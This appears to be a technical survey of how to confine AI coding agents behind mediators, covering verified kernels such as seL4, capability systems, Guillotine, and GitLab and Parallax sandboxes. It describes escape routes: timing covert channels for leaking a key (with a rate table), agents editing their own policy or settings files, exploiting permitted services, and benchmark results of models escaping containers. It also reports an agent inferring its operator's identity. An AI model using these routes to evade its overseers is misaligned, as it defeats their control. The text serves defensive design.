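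CaMeL's guarantees depend on how well the interpreter tracks its labels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a language designed for security. The labels don't automatically carry over from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that several agents, each protected by CaMeL, can still form an unprotected system, because one agent's untrusted data may reach another as a trusted instruction. They propose a separate channel for untrusted data.

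### Work that doesn't follow a plan

A plan fixed in advance is a poor fit for open-ended work. To repair a test, an agent normally runs it, reads the error message and decides which file to open. CaMeL's privileged model can't read the message, because it comes from untrusted code. It could plan a loop in which the quarantined model proposes new source text until the tests pass, but the plan may have no branch for a failure caused by a missing database. Showing the privileged model the message so it can replan would expose it to any injection in the message. Bouras and colleagues note that CaMeL's published evaluation covered web and email agents but not coding.

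This objection applies to CaMeL's fixed plan, which other capability systems don't need. CapScope fixes the permissions in advance but lets the agents choose their steps, and TACIT's agent can write a new program after each result. The drawback is that untrusted text can influence every step, within the limits of the references the agent holds. For the repair, that still seems the better compromise, as long as those references are narrow and someone reviews the pull request.

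### How ambient authority returns

Compilers, shells and native libraries (program code compiled for a particular processor) expect to open any file by its path. The short program above avoided this problem by assuming that the tests run in the same restricted language, but real tests often start a compiler, a shell or a database. TACIT lets the agent start programs from a list of permitted commands, but the Scala compiler cannot control what those programs do once they start. Bouras and colleagues have the same problem with pytest, a common tool for running Python tests, because it executes the project's own code. Both groups recommend adding a sandbox. Cloudflare avoids the problem by accepting only JavaScript, WebAssembly and languages it can translate into them, which rules out many of the tools a coding agent needs.

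The best reply is to keep ambient authority but leave almost nothing it can reach. The operator can run the compiler and the tests in a disposable worker like the one described earlier, where programs can open any path but won't find the private key. The agent's reference to the worker has a single method, which runs the tests and returns their output.

A broad capability brings back the original problem. If the operator gives the agent a reference to the developer's whole home folder, the agent can name the key inside it. A reference that runs any shell command is broader still. CapScope has a milder form of this weakness because it permits common search commands that can read files outside an agent's permitted folders. The CapScope paper therefore says that the system doesn't protect confidentiality.

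Operators often grant too much access so that the agent doesn't get stuck. CapScope can instead ask the user to approve one extra permission during the task, although Bouras and colleagues turned this off for their experiment. Narrow interfaces also take work to write. Odersky and colleagues needed about 1,000 lines for the parts that all of TACIT's agents share, plus a few hundred lines for each customer-service domain they tested. They consider this comparable to the tool descriptions that the interfaces replace.

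### Trust in the language runtime

If a language enforces the capabilities, its runtime or compiler becomes part of the trusted computing base. Cloudflare depends on V8, and Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors. The company therefore installs V8's security fixes within 24 hours and runs the whole process in a second sandbox. That sandbox has an empty filesystem and no network, so the process can only contact other local programs through sockets. eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* reports that researchers read a secret they had planted in another isolate on Cloudflare's production servers, and that the company has since mitigated the attack.

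TACIT depends on the Scala compiler, whose capability tracking is still experimental, and on the library that carries out the agent's calls. Neither V8 nor a full compiler is small enough to meet Anderson's third requirement. Some kernels, such as seL4, enforce capabilities themselves, so a bug in a language runtime doesn't give its process any new capabilities.

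## The case for proved kernels and separate hardware

A capability protects a resource only if the kernel that enforces it has no exploitable bugs. Nearly all the mediators described so far run on kernels or hypervisors that nobody has proved correct, and the Linux kernel under most of them has millions of lines of code. Advocates of proved kernels argue against calling a mediator unbypassable if the kernel or hypervisor under it is unproved.

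Operators have long accepted this risk because even skilled people take a long time to find and exploit a kernel flaw. An agent can search a kernel's source code for as long as someone pays for the computation, and it already runs on the machine it would attack. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit 2026, a conference about a verified kernel, Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation writes that AI code analysis produced annoying junk in early 2025 but was finding critical vulnerabilities in early 2026. *Airlock* (2026), a sandbox design for rogue agents, cites a post from the security company Trail of Bits titled "VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents".

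Testing and patching reduce the number of flaws in a kernel, but an attacker needs only one. A proof covers every possible input, so if the kernel really has the proved property, even a highly skilled attacker will find no exceptions. Martin Dehnel-Wild, chief scientist of Kry10, which builds an operating system on seL4, describes security more modestly in his abstract, as making attacks so costly that adversaries go elsewhere. That standard gives less assurance against a confined agent, because the agent has no easier target to turn to.

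### Separate machines on one processor

Early designers tried to meet Anderson's requirements with a security kernel that imposed a single policy on every program. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) explains how this failed for programs such as the one that managed print jobs. Military policy let information flow from lower security levels to higher ones, but not back. The print program had to read files at every level, so it ran at the highest. It then couldn't delete a lower-level file after printing it, because the kernel treated the deletion as a forbidden downward flow. Designers exempted such programs from the policy and called them trusted processes. Verifiers then had to check the kernel and all the exempt programs together, and they had no formal model of what to prove about an exempt program.

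Rushby's alternative starts with separate computers. Each user has a private machine, connected by a dedicated line to a file server that runs a single program. Only the file server has to enforce the policy, because the users have no other connection to each other. A separation kernel then moves all these machines onto one processor and gives each component an environment indistinguishable from a computer of its own. The policy stays in the components rather than the kernel.

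One of Rushby's examples closely resembles a mediation layer. A device between a computer and a network encrypts the user data the computer sends. The software on the computer's side is too large to verify, and it has to send some information, such as packet headers, to the network side unencrypted. Rushby put a small program called a censor on that unencrypted line to check that the traffic looks like legitimate headers and not like user data. The censor is the only software that performs a security-critical task. The rest of the protection comes from having no other unencrypted line. Some illicit information can still get through the censor disguised as headers.

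In the repair, the agent would take the place of the unverified software, and the mediator would take the place of the censor. The agent is connected to the mediator, which is connected to the network. The agent has no connection to the network card or to the part of the disk that holds the private key.

### The property to prove

The kernel has to guarantee that components can communicate only through the listed lines. Proving this directly is awkward, because some information is allowed to flow between components and the rest is not. Rushby simplified the proof by cutting the lines. In software, a line is a shared object, such as a piece of memory that one component writes and another reads. He gives each component its own copy of the object, so nothing can pass between them that way. If the two components are then completely isolated, the shared object was the only line between them.

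It remains to state what isolation means. Take two components, red and black. Let *R*(*s*) be the part of the machine's state *s* that makes up red's imaginary private computer, and *B*(*s*) the same for black. Suppose the processor executes an operation for red and the state changes from *s* to *t*. Two conditions must hold:

*R*(*t*) = *op*(*R*(*s*))

*B*(*t*) = *B*(*s*)

Here *op* is the operation that red's private computer would have performed. Under the first condition, the result for red is the same as it would have been on its own machine. Under the second, nothing changes for black. Four further conditions cover devices and the order of execution. Only red's devices may affect red, and their effects may depend only on their own activity and red's state. Red's outputs and the next operation the processor executes for red must depend only on red's state. The same conditions apply to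 black.

Rushby illustrated the idea with the SUE, a separation kernel that a British military laboratory had built for a PDP-11 minicomputer. It took up about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. To keep it small, its designers gave each component a fixed area of memory and let it run until it gave up the processor voluntarily. A hostile component could therefore freeze the machine but couldn't get data out that way. The designers also assigned each device permanently to one component and excluded direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device copy data into memory, bypassing the processor's memory protection. Modern disks and network cards depend on DMA, so a machine for coding agents can't simply exclude it.

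### What seL4's proofs state

seL4 is a microkernel, which manages memory, processor time and messages between programs, and leaves file systems, network protocols and most device drivers to ordinary programs. Each program can use only the resources for which it holds capabilities. The research group Trustworthy Systems completed the first major proof, of functional correctness, in 2009. The seL4 project's *seL4 Proofs* lists that property and four others:

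| Property | What it states | What it means for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The kernel's C code behaves exactly as its specification describes | No request from the agent can make the kernel do something unspecified |
| Binary correctness | The compiled machine code does what the C code does | A bug in the compiler can't undo the first proof |
| Integrity | A program can't change data without authorisation | The agent can't rewrite the mediator's policy |
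| Availability | A program can't interfere with another's access to resources | The agent can't take away resources the mediator needs |
| Confidentiality | A program can't learn information without explicit authorisation | The agent can't read a private key that belongs to another component |

The last three properties hold for the specification. Functional correctness extends them to the C code, and binary correctness extends them to the machine code. Buffer overflows and similar programming errors are also impossible in the verified code, because the specification doesn't allow them. Confidentiality, which is what "information flow security" usually means, holds only between groups of programs that the kernel schedules separately, so an operator who puts the agent and the mediator in one group loses it.

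These guarantees require the operator to distribute the capabilities correctly. If she gives the agent write access to the mediator's memory, the kernel will allow the agent to write there. She can use a language called capDL to specify which component holds which capabilities, much like Rushby's list of lines. In the configurations that support it, a program with its own proof sets up the system to match this specification when it starts. Klein, Andronick and colleagues include this program in their full account of the verification.

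The verified kernel has about 10,000 lines of code. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) puts its proofs at about 480,000 lines, or about 48 for each line of code. The anonymous online overview *seL4* estimates that the original work took roughly 20 person-years. At the same ratio of proof to code, a million lines of Linux would need 48 million lines of proof, and Linux was not designed to make proofs easy.

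The project reports that in more than 15 years of use nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code. People have found defects in every kind of unverified code around it, including start-up code and the versions for several processor cores. The same developers wrote both, so the contrast is fairly good evidence that the proofs account for the difference.

### What the proofs assume

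seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the results hold. The processor must work as its formal model predicts. About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, and the parts of the kernel that manage caches, must be correct. So must about 1,200 lines of start-up code, because the proof begins once the kernel is in memory and in a consistent state. Developers have reviewed all of this by hand, which is feasible at that size.

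Devices with DMA, such as disks and network cards, are a more serious problem for a mediator because they could overwrite the kernel, so the project requires verified drivers for them. At the 2026 summit, Gus O'Hanley of Galois reported verifying an existing Ethernet driver for a deployed system, and Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney warned that the datasheets on which programmers base such proofs are often wrong or incomplete. A driver proved correct against a faulty datasheet may not be correct for the real device.

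The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing. One program can signal to another by changing how long the other's memory accesses take, even if the two share no data. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes a continuing effort to prove that seL4 prevents this. The effort depends on hardware features that most current processors lack, though an experimental RISC-V processor now has them.

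An operator also has to use a configuration that the proofs cover. A coding agent needs compilers and test tools written for Linux, so the operator would probably run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4, on a processor with several cores. The seL4 project says people have found defects in two unverified configurations, its multicore version and its use of Intel's virtualization features. According to Ryan Barry of the verification company Proofcraft, the security proofs now extend to 64-bit Arm, including the virtual processors that guest systems run on. An operator who wants the proofs to apply therefore has to choose hardware that they cover, and may have to give up some speed.

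### A verified hypervisor in production

Amazon's cloud service AWS has used proofs in a much larger product. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced a verified component that separates virtual machines on AWS's Graviton5 processors. InfoQ (2026) covered its general release in June 2026.

AWS formally verified a new component of its hypervisor and left most of the existing code unverified. The new component, written in Rust, controls all access to the memory, processor registers and devices of customers' virtual machines. The rest of the hypervisor still creates and schedules the machines, but must go through this component for any action that touches their data. A bug in the scheduler therefore shouldn't let one customer read another's memory. The proofs come to more than 330,000 lines, according to The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified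 VM isolation technology*.

Saidi states in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine preserves the confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine's private data, follows its specification, and has no runtime errors or memory safety violations. So far the verification covers the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, but for now customers must rely mainly on the company's own account of them.

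AWS markets Graviton5 for agents, and a customer could run an agent in one virtual machine and its mediator in another. The proofs would then support the claim that the agent can't read or alter the mediator's memory. But none of the listed properties covers the network settings that force the agent's traffic through the mediator, so a mistake in those settings could let traffic bypass it unmonitored, as in Kairos.

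### Agents on verified kernels

Very little published work describes running AI agents on a verified kernel. The programme of the 2026 seL4 summit has no talk on confining agents, although several speakers discuss AI, and one presents agents that help engineers build systems on seL4. The closest project there is Carrels, a Trustworthy Systems prototype that runs small services in separate containers on seL4. Its designers intend it for other server software, but it can give each new instance different access rights, which would suit an agent that needs one repository and one package.

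Designs made for agents tend to assume a proof of the kernel without supplying one. *AgenticOS* (2026) is based on a small trusted kernel that designers could formally verify or "intensively" audit, two options that give very different levels of assurance. *Right to History* (2026) cites seL4 to justify trusting its own kernel, but leaves machine-checked verification to future work. Neither kernel has seL4's guarantees just because it resembles seL4.

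### Guillotine's separate processors

Even with a proved kernel, the agent and its guard still run on the same processor. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor design for models that could threaten humanity. The design runs the model and the hypervisor on separate processor cores. Each kind of core has its own memory and caches, and no wire connects a model core to the hypervisor's memory.

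In ordinary virtual machines, the guest and hypervisor take turns on the same core and leave traces in its caches, which the guest can measure to learn about the hypervisor. Running them on separate cores leaves far fewer traces to measure. The hypervisor also becomes simpler, because it doesn't have to divide a core's time between guests or emulate devices for them.

A model core can't operate a disk, a network card or even a graphics processor. It has to make a request through a port, which is a capability for one particular device:

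1. The model core writes the request into a memory area that both kinds of core can use.
2. It sends a signal to a hypervisor core. The hardware limits how often it can do this, so a flood of signals can't stall the hypervisor.
3. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it is acceptable, operates the device itself.
4. It writes the result into the shared area and signals the model core.

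Ostia's mediator also performed operations on the program's behalf, but it depended on the kernel it shared with the program. Guillotine has no physical path for direct access. Its hypervisor cores can also pause a model core, inspect its memory, switch it off, or stop it from creating new executable code.

Mickens and colleagues add six levels of isolation. At the first level, the model can use all its ports under normal supervision. The second level restricts the ports and the third closes them. The fourth turns off all cores and disconnects the cables, the fifth damages the cables so that someone has to replace them, and the sixth destroys the installation, for example by fire or flooding. Three of seven administrators can raise the level, but lowering it takes five. If the hypervisor cores and the administrators' console lose contact, the system goes offline.

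Mickens and colleagues present only a design, with no prototype or measurements, so the overhead of sending every request to a graphics processor through the hypervisor is unknown. They write that the hypervisor "should be formally verified", and point to seL4 as evidence that this is possible. The trusted computing base also includes the special processors and a detector of malicious behaviour, which the design treats as a black box. Proving that detector correct would require a definition of malicious behaviour, which the paper leaves open.

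Guillotine is also meant for the computers that run the model, which in the repair belong to the model's provider. The developer is concerned with the machine where the agent edits files and runs tests. If the hypervisor blocked new executable code there, a newly compiled program couldn't run, so the tests would need a separate machine. The developer could get much of the benefit with two ordinary computers, one for the agent and one for the mediator, joined by a single cable. Rushby started with this arrangement before moving it onto one processor. It lacks Guillotine's ability to inspect the agent's memory, but the cable would still be the only way out for an agent that took over its own computer. The agent would have to find a flaw in the network code or the mediator on the other side.

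### The unproved mediator

A proved kernel, correctly set up, guarantees that the agent's requests can reach the outside only through the mediator. The proof doesn't cover the proxy, the file service or the policy, which all sit above the kernel. If the proxy misreads a request and forwards the private key to the wrong server, seL4 still delivers the message, as its specification requires.

Experience suggests that this part deserves the most attention. Anthropic's trouble, for example, was with its custom proxy, not the hypervisor. Iammongkol and colleagues examine four security flaws in commercial and open-source network gateways and trace all of them to the code that reads requests before the policy decision, not to the operators' policies. These cases weaken the argument that an unproved kernel is the main danger, at least for attackers who take the easiest route. They don't refute it,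 because an agent that can't get through the proxy may try the kernel next.

Proving the mediator's own code also requires a precise description of what the kernel does for it. seL4's code matches its formal specification, but Sison reports that nobody has yet proved that the specification matches the behavior described in the reference manual for programmers. The gap is largest for calls in which one program waits for another, which is how a mediator would normally receive the agent's requests. Proofs for some of these cases are nearly complete.

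### Dividing it into small parts

Defenders of proved kernels reply that nobody needs to prove the whole mediator. The operator can divide it into components with few connections, and the kernel limits what a flaw in any one of them can do. For the repair, the division might look like this:

| Component | Job | What the agent gains by taking it over |
|---|---|---|
| File service | Reads and writes a copy of the repository held in memory | Files that it can already use |
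| Relay | Decrypts the agent's web traffic and passes the requests on | Its own traffic in plain text |
| Gate | Checks each request's destination, path and method | The power to send any request that the sender can carry out |
| Sender | Adds the access token, encrypts the request and contacts the host | The token and the network connection |

The file service and the relay can remain unproved, because an agent that took them over would gain almost nothing new. This avoids a lot of proof work, since code for file systems and decryption is long and complicated. The gate and the sender still need careful proof or review. Copying the repository into memory beforehand also keeps the disk driver, which could read the private key, out of the agent's reach.

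Iammongkol and colleagues have built a gate of this kind for web services and run it on seL4. A verified program converts each request into a few numbers of fixed length and refuses any path it doesn't know. The gate combines these with the user's rights and eight rules in a block of 75 bytes, which verified code reads once from start to finish. It accepts the request if

*c* < *N* ∧ ⋁<sub>*i*=1…8</sub> (*p* = *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ∧ *m* ⊆ *m*<sub>*i*</sub> ∧ *α* ≥ *ρ*<sub>*i*</sub> ∧ *σ*<sub>*i*</sub> ⊆ *σ*)

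The gate allows a request only if the user's number of recent requests, *c*, is below a limit *N* and at least one rule matches. A rule matches if it names the requested path *p* and permits the method *m*, and if the user's role *α* and permissions *σ* are sufficient. An empty rule matches nothing, and a gate without rules refuses every request.

The proof covers every policy of this form, so the operator can edit the rules without a new proof. It also took far less effort than seL4's. Iammongkol and colleagues wrote 245 lines of specification, from which a tool generated about 4,000 lines of C code, and an automatic solver produced the proof. The rules could express the complete access list of a real firewall, and each decision took microseconds. But the language allows only exact paths, not patterns. That would be enough for an agent that needs one known package and one address for pull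 requests, but tedious for one that browses documentation.

The program that logs users in is unverified, but it runs in a separate component, so a bug there could assign a user the wrong role but couldn't alter the gate. A language model that judges requests could also run separately, where it could refuse a request but not release one that the gate has refused. Zou and colleagues count two such classifiers among the parts that AgentKernel has to trust, and call for either relying on them less or proving that the deterministic checks suffice alone.

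Iammongkol and colleagues claim only that the gate enforces its policy faithfully. Like a list of permitted hosts, the gate would still let the private key out inside a pull request. Anjana Rajan of Atalanta, a keynote speaker at the seL4 summit, warns that each component may behave exactly as proved while the system as a whole remains unpredictable.

Proofs may keep getting easier to produce, partly because of AI. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) uses AI agents to help verify xv6, a small operating system kernel, on a RISC-V processor. A small checking program can confirm every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it. But a person still has to read the theorem and its assumptions, because an agent could prove a true statement that doesn't guarantee the key is protected.

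## Whether the mediator can be kept out of the agent's reach

A correct kernel can keep the agent out of the mediator's memory. But the agent may still find a connection that bypasses the mediator, change the mediator's policy, exploit a bug in its code, or run on a machine where the sandbox was never turned on. All four designs can fail in these ways, though they differ in what the agent can send and what the mediator can't observe.

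| Design | What the agent may send | Where the check happens | What the operator has to trust | What goes unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored exits (Kairos) | Any file operation or network request | On the host, at the edge of the virtual machine | The host, the hypervisor, the file service, the proxy, the firewall rule and the model provider | Everything inside the machine, including changes to the agent's own tools |
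| Typed requests (Parallax) | Messages of a few fixed kinds | In the engine, a separate process | The whole engine, the operating system and the sandbox around the agent process | What a script does after the engine starts it |
| Capabilities (TACIT, Cloudflare Workers) | Calls to the references it holds | In the code behind each reference | The compiler or language runtime, and that code | How data moves between references, unless types or labels track it |
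| Proved kernel or separate hardware (seL4, Guillotine) | Messages over the listed connections | In the component at the other end | The hardware, the unproved drivers and start-up code, and the mediator itself | Signals through timing |

An operator can close some of the gaps in the last column by combining designs. For example, running the tests in a virtual machine greatly limits what a script can do after Parallax's engine starts it.

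### Paths that nobody listed

Hempel and colleagues assume that the monitor controls every channel. To make sure of this, the operator has to find everything the agent's environment shares with other programs, including things that are easy to overlook, such as a cache of downloaded packages. If the developer's other projects use the same cache, a package that the agent alters there may later run outside the sandbox, and a monitor on the network connection wouldn't detect this. The agent should have its own cache, which the operator deletes after the run.

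Lists of permitted hosts can also include hosts the operator doesn't expect. GitLab offers agents that run on its customers' build machines, and its *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes the sandbox that limits which hosts these agents can contact. Customers can't remove certain entries from the sandbox's list, including a name that a container uses to reach the machine it runs on. The agent may therefore be able to connect to other programs on that machine, even if their owners never expected it to.

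Two optional GitLab settings, both off by default, widen the access further. One opens every Unix socket on the host, although an egress proxy needs only one socket. The other adds more than 100 domains, including package registries, code hosts and cloud storage services where anyone can open an account. GitLab warns that data could leave through these domains. The repair needs a single registry, so the operator should list that registry by name and leave the second setting off.

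Information can also reach the agent by unlisted paths. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in April 2026 that an agent in a sandbox on its research platform had identified the institute by name and inferred a human operator's identity, despite initial countermeasures. A monitor that checks effects can't block this, because an agent that only learns something produces no effect. The operator has to remove such clues beforehand, for example by giving the machine a neutral name and keeping her own name out of its files.

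### The link to the model provider

The model provider receives nearly everything the agent reads, and neither Kairos nor Parallax blocks any of it. Hempel and colleagues assume the provider will not collude with the attacker. That is reasonable for an established company, but the attacker may be another of its customers. If the agent's environment can send requests under any account, data could end up in an account the attacker can read. The proxy should therefore add the operator's account key itself and reject any request that arrives with a different one. It should also permit only the address that answers model requests, because a provider may offer file storage and other services under the same host name.

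Tools that the provider runs are another gap. If the model can start a web search on the provider's computers, the request goes out from there and bypasses the operator's proxy. An operator who wants to mediate every request has to switch such tools off and supply her own.

The operator can also limit which programs use the link. In Kairos, the loop program and the tests share a virtual machine, so the downloaded package's code can contact the provider too. If the tests run in a disposable worker without network access, only the model process can contact the provider. The test output still goes to the provider in the next request, so the worker must not contain any secret the provider shouldn't see.

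A log of this traffic lets the operator find out later what the agent disclosed. But the log also contains, in plain text, every file the agent sent to the model, so she has to protect it as carefully as the repository.

### Covert channels

The computer scientist Butler Lampson introduced the term "covert channel" in a 1973 note on confinement. For example, a program that can't send a secret openly may still be able to encode it in the timing of permitted requests, and anyone who sees the requests arrive can read it.

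Suppose the agent has obtained a 256-bit private key and can contact only the package registry, where an accomplice can see its requests arrive. It could pause briefly before a request to signal a 0, and pause longer to signal a 1. If it sends *r* signals per second and the accomplice misreads a fraction *p* of them, the transfer takes at least *T* seconds:

*T* = 256 / (*r* · *C*)

*C* = 1 + *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

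Here *C* is the number of bits each signal carries once the sender adds enough redundancy to correct the errors. It is 1 if the accomplice misreads nothing and about 0.53 if he misreads one signal in ten.

| Signals | Time without errors | Time with one in ten misread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per second | 26 seconds | 48 seconds |
| 1 per second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 8 minutes 2 seconds |
| 1 every 10 seconds | 43 minutes | 80 minutes |
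| 1 per minute | 4 hours 16 minutes | 8 hours 2 minutes |

These rates are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. They suggest that even a slow channel could carry a key within a working day. Larger amounts of data are safer, since a megabyte of source code would take about 93 days at one bit per second.

The mediator can slow the channel by releasing requests only at fixed times. If it released at most one identical-looking request every ten seconds, the accomplice could learn only whether a request came in each interval, which is one bit. Sending the key would take at least 43 minutes. But legitimate requests would also wait, five seconds on average, and the agent could still signal through its choice of request if the requests differed.

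Keeping the key out of the agent's environment works better, because the agent can't leak a secret it has never had. Covert channels therefore matter mainly for short secrets the agent has to read, such as a password for a test database.

An attacker has little reason to use a slow channel if an ordinary one is open. A 4,000-byte commit has room for 125 32-byte keys, and if the mediator doesn't recognise a key in the commit, the whole transfer takes one request. Neither Kairos's guarantees nor seL4's confidentiality proof covers signals sent through timing, and Fokou excludes leaks through the timing of the model's own computations. These exclusions are sensible for current coding agents, as long as an operator with a short, valuable secret knows about them.

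### Policy that the agent can change

A mediator allows whatever its policy permits, so an agent that can edit the policy can give itself access without bypassing the mediator.

Prompt rules are especially easy to undermine. *Ring-0 by Default* points out that they reach the model in the same input as the untrusted text they are supposed to govern, so injected text can override them. The paper concludes that prompt rules meet none of Anderson's three requirements.

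Policy in a file is safer, provided the agent can't write to it. In its guidance, NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, notes that some coding tools keep lists of allowed and forbidden commands in the project's own folder. An agent that can write anywhere in the repository could change the rules for its next command. The same folder may contain instruction files that the agent reads in every session and settings that start helper programs, often outside the sandbox. A harmful change there can also spread to everyone who copies the repository.

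Files outside the repository need protection too. A developer's shell runs some of them automatically, and other tools read server addresses from them. The red team recommends four levels of control:

1. A company-wide list forbids access to the most sensitive files, and neither a user's settings nor her approval can override it.
2. The agent may read and write freely in its working directory, except for configuration files.
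3. The operator permits specific exceptions that a task requires.
4. Everything else needs the user's approval each time.

The team acknowledges that people who see many approval requests start to accept them without reading, which weakens the fourth level. The first level matters because it protects the policy even from a careless user. Approval can't lift the ban on writing to configuration files, so an agent whose repair needed a new setting would have to stop and ask the developer to make the change by hand.

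Deployed agents don't meet this standard. *Ring-0 by Default* compares coding agents with 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and finds a close equivalent for only 11 and none for 65. In its experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, access checks applied to individual tools rather than to the whole process, and each agent could write to its own settings file in at least one mode. The experiments didn't test whether the agents would then use the changed settings, and a sandbox around the whole program could still block the writes. The paper also recommends keeping an append-only log of all tool calls outside the agent, because an agent that can edit its own log can hide a change to its policy.

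GitLab lets projects keep network policy in a repository file. According to GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows*, GitLab protects the file with rules on who can change a branch and who must approve changes. It reads the flow configuration only from the project's default branch, so an agent's edit has no effect until somebody merges it. An agent whose account can't merge can therefore propose a policy but not put it into force.

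This arrangement depends on the reviewer noticing the edit. A hurried reviewer could miss one changed line of policy in a repair that also changes thirty source files. GitLab warns that the file also controls commands that run during flow setup, so a change affects more people than its author. The mediator could help by refusing any pull request that changes the policy file, since repairing a test shouldn't require it.

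Administrators can limit the damage from a bad merge. In GitLab's strict mode, a project can forbid additional hosts but can't permit any that the administrator hasn't listed. In the flexible mode, the mediator adds the project's permitted hosts to the administrator's. If a careless reviewer approved an agent's edit, only the strict mode would stop that edit from allowing access to an unlisted host.

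Fokou protects the agent's memory less strictly than the engine's settings. The agent can write to its memory once the classifier or a stricter check approves the text, and to a file of standing instructions once a separate model approves it. A personal assistant needs to remember things, but an outsider's instruction that looks like an ordinary note could pass the check and influence later sessions. For the repair, the operator can avoid this by discarding the agent's memory when the task ends.

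### Flaws in the mediator and the services behind it

The agent has to communicate with the mediator, so it can also send the mediator malformed or unexpected input. The services behind the mediator are exposed in the same way. According to InfoQ (2026), when a sandbox permits access to package registries and internal development services, the agent can attack those too. This risk also exists with ordinary software, but an agent can reason about a service and look for an unintended way through it.

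Companies often run an internal copy of a package registry so that their build machines need no access to the public internet. The registry must accept requests from the agent, and it may have access to other internal systems that the agent lacks. If the agent exploits a flaw in the registry, the attack passes through the mediator as traffic to a permitted host. The operator should therefore treat such a service as part of the boundary, install its security updates promptly, and give it only the access it needs to serve packages. The operator can also put a filter in front of it that accepts only well-formed download requests.

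*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models exploit flaws in the sandbox itself. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks in which an agent must escape a container with a known, deliberately added weakness. In the original March 2026 results, the best models reliably escaped through common configuration mistakes but solved none of the tasks in the two hardest groups. Within two months of publication, a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had solved every task at least once in five attempts.

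The newer models had a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times that of the original models, so part of the improvement may come from the extra computation. The benchmark also favours the attacker. Each agent knew it was in a container and that its goal was to escape, nobody was monitoring it, and every container had an exploitable weakness. The results therefore show that an operator can't rely on a known flaw being too difficult for an agent to exploit, but not how often an agent would escape from a well-maintained system or whether it could find an unknown flaw.

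Price offers little protection either. Many of the original attempts cost about a dollar. If each attempt has an independent probability *q* of success, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each attempt independently has a *q* = 5% chance of success, an agent that makes *n* = 20 attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, for roughly 20 dollars. An operator who lets a suspicious agent keep trying therefore takes a much larger risk than the success rate of one attempt suggests.

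Failed attempts are sometimes easy to notice. The sandbox stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, and in 47% to 65% of the failures of the other three newer models. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would attract attention and end the agent's work. That reasoning holds only if somebody investigates the crash. Many systems restart a crashed container automatically, which would give the agent another attempt, so a mediation layer should keep the crashed environment closed until a person has looked at it.

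Marchand and colleagues recommend treating an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary rights. The argument is that the agent would have to get through two different boundaries, and the second, the hypervisor, exposes far less code. Their tasks exclude hypervisor escapes, so the results don't measure how much safer this arrangement is. Neither boundary protects against flaws in the proxy or in a permitted service. Such flaws have mattered in practice, including in Anthropic's own proxy and in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

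### Protection that never started

A sandbox needs certain kernel features and permissions. If one is missing, the program that starts the agent can fail closed, by stopping, or fail open, by continuing without the sandbox.

GitLab's flows fail open by default. If the sandbox software isn't installed or lacks the permissions it needs, the flow runs anyway and a warning appears in the job's log. The network policy then doesn't apply, so the flow can contact any server the build machine can reach. An operator who doesn't read the log could remain unaware that her list of permitted hosts isn't being enforced.

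A setting makes the job fail instead. The owner of the top-level group or an administrator can turn it on, and individual projects can't turn it off. GitLab still acknowledges that it can't guarantee isolation for projects that use their own container image or set-up script, because the check looks for the sandbox program by name and these projects decide which program has that name. GitLab also recommends restricting traffic outside the sandbox, for example with a firewall on the build machine. This is good advice whatever the setting, because the firewall still restricts traffic from a flow that starts without its sandbox.

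A sandbox may be set to fail open so that people can keep working. GitLab's incident report *2026-06-03* (2026) describes a change to the default configuration that didn't work with the sandbox's proxy. With the sandbox on, new projects and others using the default set-up couldn't start flows until GitLab rolled out a fix. Projects with their own set-ups weren't affected. A developer who needs a repair that afternoon may regard the sandbox as the problem. The operator should decide in advance who may suspend it and for how long, so that nobody has to decide in a hurry.

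Fokou's rule that Parallax must refuse to start if a probe succeeds conflicts with the documentation for OpenParallax, his implementation. The documentation calls the sandbox "best-effort" and says that on systems that don't support it, the agent starts without it and logs the gap. Another page says, "The agent never fails to start because of sandboxing."

The protection also depends on the operating system. On Windows, the sandbox stops the agent process from starting other programs but doesn't restrict its access to files or the network. OpenParallax runs only the probe that tests whether the agent can start programs there. A Windows machine could therefore pass every probe that runs even though the operating system wouldn't stop a compromised agent process from reading the developer's private key. For Linux, the overview lists network restrictions as available from kernel version 6.7,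 while OpenParallax's *Linux* describes them as planned. An operator can resolve such contradictions only by testing the installed version.

Failing closed is more common once a mediator is running. Hempel and colleagues use a model to judge deferred effects, and they treat a failed call or an answer they can't interpret as a refusal. *Ring-0 by Default* tested five kinds of failed reply from the models that approve actions in Claude Code and Codex CLI. Both products blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries.

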